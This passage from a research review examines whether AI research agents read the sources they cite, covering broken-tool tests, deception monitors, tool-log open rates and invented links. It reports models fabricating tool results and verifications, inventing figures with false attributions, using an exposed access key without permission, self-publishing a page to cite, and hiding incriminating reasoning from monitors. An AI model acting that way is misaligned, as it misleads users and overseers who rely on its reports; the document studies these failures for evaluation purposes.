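| CharXiv, a set of questions about charts | The image | Deceptive replies | 87% | 9% |
| Coding tasks | Something essential, such as network access | Deceptive replies | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | A question that has an answer | Share of such questions the model declined | 44% | 53% |

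The chart test most closely resembles describing an unread source. In that test, o3 gave deceptive replies to almost nine in ten questions, while the newer model rarely did.

The gain on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of unanswerable questions, was much smaller, and gpt-5-thinking still failed to decline nearly half of them. The large gains came in situations OpenAI had trained on. This may mean the model learned to recognise a broken tool or a missing image more than it learned to decline whenever it can't answer, but the tests use different measures, so their results can't confirm this.

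The browsing result for o3 differs from that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which almost always reported explicit errors honestly in Sethi and colleagues' simple lookups. One likely reason is that o3 could answer many web questions from memory. OpenAI doesn't separate disabled tools from error codes in this result, so it is unclear how o3 responds to a plain error message.

### The broken search tool in 2026

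OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test called Broken Search Tool. The model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 77.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%.

A correct answer from memory therefore counts as a failure if the model doesn't say that it couldn't search. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions that its products use to prevent such behaviour. Without those instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave no sign that it had been unable to search, and it failed 77.8% of the time. So that figure isn't the rate that ChatGPT users would have met, and it doesn't show that the model was worse than gpt-5-thinking, whose rate was 11%.

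The size of the improvement depends heavily on the version of the test. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it said GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. The percentages it published on 29 September imply a factor of about 49. OpenAI revised the test between those dates, which probably explains the difference, though it called the changes slight. When a model fails only once or twice in a hundred cases, a few more failures change the ratio greatly.

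Ratios also don't show how often a model still fails. On the revised test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model in Astra's family. If GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was again 77.8%, GPT-6 Sol's would be about 5%. The older version of Luna, another model in the family, failed nearly three times as often as the newer one, so the newer Luna could still have failed in a third of cases.

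Extra time made little difference to Astra's failure rate. OpenAI gave it simulated time budgets to imitate "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Astra failed in 3.0% of cases with four minutes, 3.3% with either thirty minutes or four hours, and 2.5% with a year.

A related test, Coding Deception, covers explicit false statements in the model's final reply, such as claims to have completed an action, had access to a tool, or verified something. The equivalent in a research report is a false claim to have read the full article. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra and, on the revised test, nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and doesn't expect the same rates in ordinary use.

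### Anthropic's prompts with absent tools and files

Anthropic uses the term "input hallucination" for cases such as a model inventing a file's contents or pretending to have a tool. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the April 2026 card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with 1,000 prompts. Half require a tool the model doesn't have. The other half refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder. The score is the share of replies in which the model invents nothing.

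| Model | Unavailable tool | Missing attachment or text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.1% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0% | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 91.8% |

Opus 4.6 invented something in 74% of the prompts that needed an unavailable tool, which was worse than the older Opus 4.5. The earlier models often made up both a tool call and its result, as if a database had returned it, while Mythos Preview told the user that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Fabricated results are particularly relevant to research agents because a user may mistake them for part of a genuine log.

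The honesty chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 has sections on human feedback, factual questions, multilingual accuracy and false premises, but none on missing tools. The model's poor score on missing tools appeared two months later, as a comparison for a better model.

The figures for Opus 4.7 also come from Anthropic. The news article *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) says its publisher could not independently verify them. If Anthropic used the same 500 missing-attachment prompts, the two-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance.

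Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, among others, so these scores are for older models. Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, still made false claims about its work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* cites two cases from the model's card, one in which the model said it was looking after proposed code changes when it wasn't, and one in which it fabricated a verification. These cases don't show how often this happens. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

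### Monitoring conversations with users

A test with a disabled tool can't show how often users encounter false claims. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI ran an automated monitor over the reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

OpenAI checked the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. It estimated a precision of 81% (the share of flags that are right) and a recall of 84% (the share of deceptive replies that the monitor flags). If both held for real traffic, the true rate would follow from

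$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}},$$

which gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking.

The monitor's precision may well be lower in real traffic because deception is rare there. Suppose 200 of 10,000 replies are deceptive and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would then raise 168 correct flags and 98 false ones, so its precision would be 63%. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either rate, as long as the monitor makes similar errors on both.

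These percentages also cover every kind of deception in every kind of conversation, including many in which nobody asked for a source, so they don't measure the share of research reports that describe pages the agent never read.

In one category, gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3: deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI adds that in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added a category called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour it had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Avoiding a citation is a different fault from inventing one, but both leave the reader unable to trace a claim.

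Before releasing Astra, OpenAI estimated how the model would behave by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. It kept each earlier conversation fixed, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitor raised low-severity flags on 13.62% of the tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories flagged less often for Astra. The totals also include other misbehaviour, such as attempts to cheat on a task, so they aren't rates of false claims.

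Some of this drop in flags could also come from reasoning that reveals less. OpenAI judged the misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. OpenAI notes that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. Even so, access to the reasoning is developers' main advantage over outside auditors, and it seems to be becoming less useful.

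### Citations that agents manufactured

In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. Two involve made-up sourcing. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that was looking for earnings figures for a California county and used an exposed access key without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it invented them and attributed them to a legitimate source.

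In the other case, an agent had to name lakes larger than five million square metres and support its answer with a citation from its browser. It found the right lakes but couldn't provide the citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. A reader who followed the link would have found a working page that supported the claim, and would have needed the tool log to discover that the agent had written the page.

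The cases come from training and evaluation over the preceding six months. OpenAI cautions that they don't show how often such problems arise, according to Realtid's *Avslöjandet*. OpenAI's staff decide which incidents to publish, but the company's new reporting framework favours early disclosure and, according to *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026), allows it to publish a report before explaining or fixing the behaviour.

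### Who sets and grades the tests

Developers choose the tasks, the comparison models and the rule for what counts as a failure. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim complains of "a private company grading its own homework". He was writing about safeguards against cyberattacks, which a British government institute had at least partly tested. His objection applies more strongly to Broken Search Tool, because OpenAI's description includes neither the prompts nor the replies, so outsiders can't check how the grader treated a reply that mentioned the missing search only in passing.

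OpenAI states that it built several of Astra's other alignment tests after training had finished, so the model could not have practised on them. It does not say this in its description of Broken Search Tool. It would be useful to know whether OpenAI also built that test after training, because GPT-5's training tasks closely resembled its tests.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Apollo Research, an outside firm that tested Astra for strategic deception, found such awareness in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Transformer raises the same concern about OpenAI's results. Anthropic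 reports more of this awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

OpenAI's replay offers some evidence against this explanation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. But those were coding tasks, and a model may recognise a test more easily when it is asked a question that plainly needs a search and has no search tool.

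When developers test research agents, the fault they simulate matters at least as much as how they grade the response. A model can score well on these tests by noticing that a tool, image or attachment is missing altogether. But in experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents gave false answers most often when a tool worked and returned only part of the data. A model that reliably admits it has no search tool could still summarise an article from its first two paragraphs.

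## Logs of which cited pages were opened

To measure how often an agent with working tools cites pages it never opens, researchers compare the links in its finished report with its tool log. Tests with a disabled search tool can't measure this. Some developer interfaces provide tool logs, and researchers can also get them by running open agents themselves or by recording the data that a chat service sends to the browser.

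### From a log to an open rate

Computing an open rate (the share of cited links that the agent successfully opened while writing the report) takes four steps:

1. Extract the links from the finished report.
2. Normalise the addresses, so that different forms of the same address match. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations by models with web search, follows redirects first, because Google's Gemini cites proxy addresses, and then strips tracking codes. Count each source once.
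3. Match the cited addresses to the successful fetches in the log.
4. Check that each matching fetch returned usable text.

If $C$ is the set of cited sources after normalisation, $F$ the set of pages with a successful fetch, and $U$ the part of $F$ that returned usable text, then

$$\text{open rate} = \frac{|C \cap F|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{open rate with usable text} = \frac{|C \cap U|}{|C|}.$$

Suppose a report cites ten links, two of which lead to the abstract page and the PDF of one paper. Merging these leaves nine sources. The log contains six successful fetches. Three match a cited address exactly, two more match once tracking codes are removed, and the sixth is for a page the report doesn't cite. The open rate is 5/9, or 56%. If one of the five matching fetches returned a CAPTCHA puzzle and another returned only a menu, then only three of the nine sources, or 33%, returned usable text.

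The last step can change a result considerably. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) fetched the sources cited in ExpertQA, a collection of experts' questions with sourced answers, to check whether the pages still supported the claims. When it treated every success code as real content, 274 sources seemed to have stopped supporting their claims. In 217 of these cases (79%), the server had returned unusable content: 96 error, substitute or parked pages, 73 pages that blocked or challenged the visitor, and 48 empty shells or partial pages.

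When measuring an open rate, this check should use the text stored in the log, because a later fetch can fail where the agent's succeeded, and some kinds of site fail more often than others. *Verified Misguidance* could retrieve only 231,105 of 396,670 cited addresses (58.3%). Forums and question-and-answer sites fell from 16.6% of the sources before retrieval to 8.6% afterwards, mainly because many of them block automated visitors.

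The log may be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) reports that 7% of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-4o models did not appear in their search logs. OpenAI may have trimmed the logs, or the models may have cited pages from memory. The paper also counts every page listed in a search log as "visited", so a "visited" page may not have been opened. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), an audit of biomedical research agents, avoids this ambiguity by separately recording the documents an agent retrieved, the documents it read and the sentences it cited.

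### Open rates of six research systems

Singha Roy and colleagues ran their systems on four sets of questions. The largest was ResearcherBench, with 65 questions about current AI research. They prompted the model in the web-search systems to write a structured report, ground every factual claim in sources it retrieved, and cite those sources. They did not tell the model to open the sources.

On ResearcherBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fetched 34 of 1,458:

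$$\frac{95}{496} = 19.2\%, \qquad \frac{34}{1{,}458} = 2.3\%.$$

The other three sets were the expert-written part of ScholarQA-CS2 (25 questions) and selections from DeepResearch Bench II (18) and ResearchRubrics (17). The last column of the table gives the total counts for all four sets.

| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
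| QUEST | 73.8% | 64.9% | 30.5% | 29.4% | 57.4% (341 of 594) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7% | 30.0% | 16.1% | 28.2% | 25.1% (395 of 1,574) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% | 13.3% | 9.3% | 8.9% | 14.0% (173 of 1,233) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.0% (67 of 3,303) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% (36 of 3,060) |
| DR Tulu | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% (5 of 2,120) |

DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents. DR Tulu has a browsing tool but used it only five times across all four question sets. QUEST's rate on ResearchRubrics was less than half its rate on ResearcherBench, so each percentage applies only to the question set it was measured on.

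The averages also hide large differences between reports. Luna opened none of its cited pages in 45 of its 65 ResearcherBench reports, and Sonnet 5 opened none in 44 of 65. In its other 20 reports, Luna opened almost five cited pages on average. Its reports cited about eight sources each, so it may well have opened more than half of the cited pages in those 20. Sonnet 5 opened fewer than two cited pages on average in its other 21 reports, and it cited about 22 sources per report, so its much lower open rate comes partly from citing more sources.

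These logs record only which pages an agent opened. They can show that a report cited a page the agent never opened, but not whether the report falsely claimed that the agent had read it. Singha Roy and colleagues did not count such false claims. To find them, a researcher would have to check how each report describes its unopened sources.

### Why the rates are not directly comparable

The systems receive different amounts of text before they open anything. Singha Roy and colleagues could see Luna's search results, which were typically about a hundred words each. The documents behind each of Luna's ResearcherBench reports totaled a median of about 78,000 words, or around 9,000 words per document. One result therefore contained about 1% of a typical source, though several searches could return different passages from the same source.

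Nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how much text the two Claude models received from search results, because Anthropic encrypts those results. The rates of 2% and 1% count only full-page fetches. If the search results contain long passages, Claude may have received far more source text than those fetches provided. If the passages are short, Claude wrote most of its reports from very little text. An agent using a search tool like the one in *CITECHOICE*, which returns long passages, could have an open rate of zero and still receive several pages of text from every source.

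QUEST's high rate has the opposite problem, because it receives only another model's extract of each page it visits. QUEST states its goal beforehand, so the extract could easily omit a limitation unrelated to that goal. QUEST's count may also include failed visits, whereas Claude's includes only successful fetches.

Gemini Deep Research exposes no browsing steps, so there is no figure for the share of its cited pages that it opened. It cited more documents per report than any other system on ResearcherBench, about 39, so the missing log matters more than it would for a system that cites only a few.

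The ranking in the table is therefore unreliable, except perhaps between Luna and Sol, which used the same search tool. The best-supported result is that these two models, whose search results the researchers could inspect, did not open most of the pages they cited.

On ResearcherBench, QUEST opened nearly four times as large a share of its sources as Luna did, but its conclusions were less faithful. The researchers' automated judge found that 55% of QUEST's main conclusions needed at least a material correction, compared with 29% of Luna's. The systems use different models and tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of opening a page. When the researchers gave the same model the full texts, its conclusions improved, but mostly when it was also told to stay close to the evidence.

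### Many searches, few visits

Agents that answer single questions also search far more often than they open documents. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight models on 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each search returned five results with snippets of up to 512 tokens (nearly 400 words), and a separate call fetched a whole document. Depending on the model, the median was 14 to 33 searches per question but only one to three document fetches.

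GLM 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches and two page visits. Tongyi DeepResearch made three visits and answered 52.2% correctly, partly because 38% of its runs ended without an answer. Accuracy correlated much more closely with the share of relevant evidence the searches found than with the number of searches.

Leaving pages unopened can thus be sensible. A 400-word snippet will often contain the name or date an agent needs, and reading the rest of the page then adds little. But a research report also describes how studies were done and where their results apply, and snippets seldom include those details. Liu and colleagues tested short answers, so their results can't show how well agents would manage a literature review with two page visits.

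### What ChatGPT retrieved, cited and opened

The largest outside record of which pages a consumer AI product opened comes from RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026). RESONEO is a French firm that advises companies on how to appear in search results and chatbot answers, and Search Engine Journal points out that it also gives away the browser extension that captured the data. The study covers ordinary ChatGPT search, not OpenAI's deep research product, so its rates provide little direct evidence about long reports.

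RESONEO captured 1,249 ChatGPT answers in July 2026, 682 from the fast "instant" mode and 567 from the slower "thinking" mode. The extension recorded the raw data that OpenAI's servers sent to the browser. The firm used the same prompts on free and paid accounts in several countries. It chose the prompts to cover topics that included news, shopping, health and local businesses, so they are not a random sample of what people ask.

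The study counts pairs of an answer and a page. A page that appears in two answers counts twice, but a page that appears twice in one answer counts once. Its detailed counts are:

| Stage | Answer-and-page pairs | Share of listed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the panel of sources beside the answer | 61,332 | 100% |
| Attached to a citation in the answer | 7,616 | 12.4% |
| First source named in a citation | 5,032 | 8.2% |
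| Opened by the model | 759 | 1.2% |

The openings are a separate count and not a subset of the row above, because the model also opened pages it didn't cite.

The study's headline figures are about 58,000 addresses retrieved, 7,600 promoted to sources, 5,000 cited and 760 opened. The last three are rounded from the numbers in the table. The first probably comes from another count in the study, which separates 57,853 pages that ChatGPT only retrieved from 440 that the data listed as opened, for a total of 58,293. The panel has about 3,000 more addresses than that, some of which may be links that ChatGPT added without retrieving the page.

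Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack*, an article by RESONEO's co-founder Olivier de Segonzac, gives 61,332 addresses, 5,032 lead sources and 759 openings. It uses the panel count, while the study's headline uses the smaller one. The article also mentions 88,000 search results and 26,900 distinct pages, which are consistent with the other totals because they count the same material before removing repeats within an answer and after removing repeats between answers.

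The 1.2% is not an open rate in the sense used for research agents, because its denominator is every listed page instead of every cited one. RESONEO's other counts allow a closer comparison. ChatGPT cited 326 of the 440 pages listed as opened (74%) and 4,303 of the 57,853 it merely retrieved (7%). The open rate among those cited pages is

$$\frac{326}{326 + 4{,}303} = 7.0\%.$$

The calculation leaves out 319 openings that RESONEO could trace only through the citations themselves. Including them would bring the rate to about 13%. ChatGPT's search seems to have opened roughly one in ten of the retrieved pages it cited, a rate between those of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in the research reports.

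The true number of openings is probably higher than 759. Around 21 July, OpenAI removed several details from the data it sends to the browser. After that, RESONEO could no longer detect pages that the model opened but the answer did not cite.

ChatGPT may just as well open the pages it was already likely to cite, so the 74% and the 7% don't show that opening a page leads ChatGPT to cite it. According to RESONEO, the pages it opens are mostly official documents, regulations and other primary sources, which a careful answer would often cite anyway.

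### Free and paid modes

Nearly all the page openings came from paying users who had chosen the thinking mode. The first three rows show medians per answer.

| | Free account, instant mode | Paid account, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1 | 6 |
| Pages retrieved | 11 | 100 |
| Different websites | 8 | 28 |
| Answers with at least one opened page | 2 in total | 174, or 31% |

In those 174 answers, ChatGPT opened 757 pages, an average of just over four per answer. As with Luna's reports, the model usually opened either no pages or several. Elsewhere, RESONEO reports that one in six paid thinking conversations included an opened page, but the 31% figure is based on published counts.

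Search Engine Land states that all 759 openings happened in thinking mode, which overlooks the two on free accounts. It also reports that 93% of instant answers involved no opened page, which would leave dozens with at least one. The article doesn't explain this discrepancy. Openings were rare in instant mode on any of these counts, so the main result doesn't change.

The division between free and paid users may already be out of date. By August, OpenAI had given free users a "Think" option, and RESONEO repeated its prompts. Free conversations retrieved 35.3 addresses each with Think and 15.1 without it, while the figure for paid thinking at medium effort had dropped from 47.2 to 33.9. Even the free instant mode showed reasoning in 96.7% of answers, up from 0.6% in July. The Search Engine Land article gives no new count of opened pages, so it is unclear whether free users' answers draw on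 more opened pages than they did in July.

### Snippets and stored copies

When ChatGPT didn't open a page, it received the page's address, title and usually a snippet. On free accounts, most snippets came from OpenAI's own index and were cut off at about 202 characters, or about 35 words. In paid thinking mode, about three quarters of the results came from copies of Google's results page, with a median snippet length of 159 characters. Paying users got more sources and more opened pages, but not longer snippets.

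OpenAI's index stores one snippet for each page in advance, taken from the top of the page, and uses it for every question. RESONEO compared 534 cited pages with their stored snippets. Of the 463 pages with a main heading, 387 had that heading in the snippet, which left a median of 146 characters for other text. Some of those characters were image captions, dates and section names. In one case in Search Engine Land, the whole snippet was a table of contents. If an answer cites such a page for a specific finding, the finding can't have come from the snippet.

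A quarter of the results for local businesses on free accounts had no snippet. In instant mode, ChatGPT cited 14.9% of the results that had no snippet and 8.2% of those that had one, and RESONEO can't fully explain the difference. In addition, 85% of the citations in instant mode and 31% in thinking mode linked to pages that weren't in the retrieved results. Some of these links came from maps and product cards. Others look like home page addresses that the model wrote from memory, and RESONEO can't yet separate the two groups.

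For news articles, OpenAI's index instead gave the model summaries of about 1,100 characters. RESONEO could not find these summaries word for word anywhere on the web, so a machine had apparently written them. If ChatGPT then writes "the article reports", it may be describing only a summary, much as QUEST works from another model's extract. A mistake in the summary would appear in the answer even if ChatGPT reported the summary accurately.

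Even when ChatGPT opens a page, it may read an old copy. RESONEO tested this with web pages that showed a new random code at every visit, and the server recorded each code. A user with a paid account asked ChatGPT for one of these pages, and the server logged one visit. Twenty-two minutes later, a second user in another country asked for the same page and received a stored copy, with the first user's code and no new visit in the server log.

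Further tests put the limit for such reuse at around 30 minutes. After that, ChatGPT still delivered the old copy but fetched a new one in the background for the next user. Jérôme Salomon of Oncrawl, another search-marketing company, found copies still in use more than 90 days after the last logged visit by one of OpenAI's robots.

ChatGPT can read a copy of a page that OpenAI stored earlier, so a website owner can't conclude from a server log with no visits from ChatGPT that it never read the page. The page may also have changed since OpenAI stored it, so a reader who follows the link may find a different figure from the one in the answer. The answer would then look fabricated even though the model accurately reported the text it received. Only a log that keeps the returned text can show whether this happened.

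RESONEO has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells advice on how websites should respond to them. But its counts are easier to check than most marketing research, since anyone can install the extension and repeat the captures. The stored-copy experiment is also convincing on its own, because the code and the server log independently support the same explanation. The percentages are weaker evidence because they depend on which questions the firm chose, and because OpenAI changed the service within weeks.

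### Papers shown and papers inspected

An open rate covers only the sources an agent cited, so it misses relevant sources that the agent saw but passed over. Li and Zhao (2026) studied these missed sources in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, using 540 questions that each have one research paper as the answer. They call a paper "exposed" if it appeared in a list of search results given to the model, and "inspected" if the agent then searched for passages inside it. A search inside a paper counts as an inspection even if the call failed, but the agent received at least one passage from the right paper on every question where it tried to inspect that paper.

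The agent ran on a model labelled GPT-5.6 Luna. When it wrote short keyword searches, the right paper appeared in its results for 476 of the 540 questions. It inspected that paper for only 191, or 40% of the 476. The outcomes were:

| What happened to the right paper | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed and inspected | 125 | 66 |
| Exposed but not inspected | 8 | 277 |
| Never exposed | 0 | 64 |

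The agent answered correctly 65% of the time (125 of 191) when it inspected the right paper, and 3% of the time (8 of 285) when it saw the paper in the results but didn't inspect it. Inspection can't explain the whole gap, because the agent presumably chose to inspect papers that already looked promising. On more than half of all the questions, the agent saw the right paper but still answered incorrectly.

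Better searching mainly changed how the agent failed. When Li and Zhao told it to use the whole question as its search query, the right paper appeared for only 207 questions. With keyword searches, that number more than doubled and overall accuracy rose from 17.8% to 24.6%, but wrong answers in which the agent had seen the paper and not inspected it also rose, from 67 to 277.

A paper's position in the results only partly explained whether the agent inspected it. The agent later inspected 53% of papers that first appeared in the top five and 21% of those that first appeared below rank 50. Limits on text or turns may also have contributed, since they ended 167 of the 277 runs with an uninspected paper and a wrong answer. But in all 277 runs, the agent took at least one more action after the paper appeared, so it had at least one chance to inspect the paper.

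Li and Zhao also tried a rule that made the agent inspect a paper after each search before it could search again or answer. If the agent didn't choose a paper, the rule opened the highest-ranked one the agent hadn't yet inspected. The agent made 27% more inspection calls, but the number of questions on which it inspected the right paper rose only from 191 to 199. The 1,720 forced calls reached the right paper on just 22 questions. The number of correct answers stayed at 133, with 60 gained and 60 lost. A developer could therefore make an agent open considerably more papers without improving its answers.

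The exact shares would differ in other settings. The researchers had put the right papers into the searchable collection of full texts, which makes them easier to find than on the open web, and they ran each question only once per condition. A research report seldom depends on one paper, so an agent that overlooks a relevant study will usually cite another, and the reader cannot tell that the first was in the results.

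### Sources cited through another document

An agent can also take a claim from one document and cite another. Ouilhet Olmos (2026) describes such a case in *The Interface Is Downstream*. Alicia, a personal agent he built to work with his private notes, wrote that courage requires feeling the body's fear signal, and cited his note on a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. The log showed that Alicia had never retrieved that note but had retrieved one of its own earlier summaries, which contained the claim and attributed it to the note. The note contained only the book's details and a general remark about feelings, and did not mention courage.

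A reviewer examined 33 of Alicia's citations and classed 20 as relayed in this way. The summary had supplied the whole claim in 16 of those 20 and part of it in the other four. Of the 15 credited notes that the reviewer could inspect, only two fully supported the claim. One person made these judgements about one unusual system, so they can't show how common the practice is.

On the web, the same thing would happen if an agent read a news report about the study of nurses' sleep and then linked to the study. The log would list the study as unopened, and whether the claim was right would depend on the journalist. Naming the news report would be more accurate, but the agent may get no credit for it when links are counted. In one answer, Alicia wrote in Spanish that it was following a summary from the notes and then named the summary's sources. The automated audit looked only for links in brackets,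 so it recorded no citations for that answer.

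## Audits of finished reports without access to the logs

Most outside auditors have only the finished report. They can still follow the links, compare the claims with the cited pages, and look for false statements about how the agent worked.

An agent can't have opened a page that never existed. Invented links should therefore give a lower bound on the share of citations to unread pages. If $C$ is the set of cited sources and $I$ the set of cited addresses that never existed, then

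$$1 - \text{open rate} \ge \frac{|I|}{|C|}.$$

If 13 of 100 cited addresses never existed, the agent opened at most 87 of its cited pages. The true number is probably much lower, because most of the cited pages that agents don't open do exist. In the logs that Singha Roy and colleagues examined, five of six systems left about three quarters or more of their cited links unopened.

### Links with no trace in the archive

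Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch measured invented links in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, published in April 2026. Some of their data came from reports that other researchers had already collected from 23 systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. Rao and colleagues analysed ten of those systems. They also put ExpertQA's questions, which cover 32 fields, to three models with web search and gathered 168,021 URLs.

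Their program requests each address. If the server returns an error code, the connection fails or the request times out, the link counts as not resolving. They make an exception for "403 forbidden", which usually comes from sites that block automated visitors. The program then looks up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. A saved copy from any date shows the page once existed, so the link is stale. If the archive has no copy, they classify the link as hallucinated.

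The results for DeepResearch Bench were:

| System | Type | Links | Not resolving | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | Research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | Search model | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | Search model | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Search model | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
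| GPT-4.1 | Search model | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search model | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Search model | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Search model | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Search model | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

In the paper's headline ranges, 3% to 13% of links are apparently invented and 5% to 18% do not resolve. The ten systems account for 23,269 links, so the paper's total of 53,090 for DeepResearch Bench presumably covers all 23 systems.

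Rao and colleagues report that 8.2% of web addresses for ExpertQA failed to resolve, but they don't report how many were invented. They took the addresses from the search data returned with each answer, which for OpenAI's model lists the addresses "consulted" rather than those cited. A dead address on such a list is more likely to be an old entry in a search index than something the model made up.

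The two research agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, more than twice the 4.8% rate of the eight search models. But Google's Gemini agent supplied 73% of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average search model. Google's agent had almost three times the rate of Google's search models, while OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than any of OpenAI's four search models. The data therefore don't show that research agents in general invent links more often than search models.

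A typical report from Gemini's agent had about 15 apparently invented links, while a typical report from OpenAI's agent had one or two.

### How firm the lower bound is

The most obvious source of error inflates the rates that Rao and colleagues call conservative lower bounds. They concede that if a real page disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it, the test counts its address as invented. The archive has saved only part of the web, and its coverage is uneven, which may matter here because half of the DeepResearch Bench tasks are in Chinese.

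Their argument for a lower bound is based on links that their program couldn't classify. They opened 600 of these in a real browser and found that 32% worked, 57% led to a running site that blocked the visit, and 11% were dead. Their count therefore misses some dead links. But this sample came from ExpertQA, so it doesn't measure how many real pages the archive missed in the other dataset.

The table itself allows a rough correction. The archive had copies of about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent. Even if that agent invented nothing, the archive must have saved at least 65% of the real pages that it cited and that later disappeared. If the archive covers Gemini's sources equally well, its saved copies, 5.2% of all Gemini's links, stand for at most 8% that were once real:

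$$18.5\% - \frac{5.2\%}{0.65} = 10.5\%.$$

On that assumption, at least a tenth of the links from Gemini's agent never worked, while the lower bound for OpenAI's agent falls to zero. The evidence is clearer for the four OpenAI search models. They produced about 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Gaps in the archive alone are unlikely to explain that.

An invented address also doesn't prove that the source went unread. A model can open a page and then copy its address wrongly. Rao and colleagues suspect that agents combine parts of addresses they have retrieved into new, plausible ones, and an agent that does this may well have read something on the same site. The auditor's software can also introduce errors. Rao and colleagues used pattern matching to extract addresses from the text, and a pattern that cuts an address short or adds an extra character turns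 a working link into a dead one with no archived copy.

Three systems were also left out because the addresses of their links suggested that no real web search had taken place. Every link from these systems counted as invented. Leaving them out may be right, but they could be the systems that read the least. The top of the 3% to 13% range applies only to the remaining systems.

How auditors count blocked pages can matter even more. GPT-5.1's search data on ExpertQA included 15,273 Reddit addresses, and Reddit limits automated requests. Rao and colleagues checked some by hand, found that those worked, and counted all of the addresses as live. Counting them all as dead would have raised GPT-5.1's share of failed links from 8.5% to 26.7%. An agent whose search provider stores copies of Reddit pages could have received text that the auditor's program could not get.

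### A source that only the model may have seen

*Verified Misguidance* includes a case in which the auditors could not reach a source. Someone had asked which regions of the United States would have a better climate under current predictions. GPT-5 answered with a detailed passage about northern New England and linked to the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a government report. The government had closed the report's site in June 2025. The researchers collected GPT-5's answers in March and April 2026, so the page it cited had been offline for about nine months.

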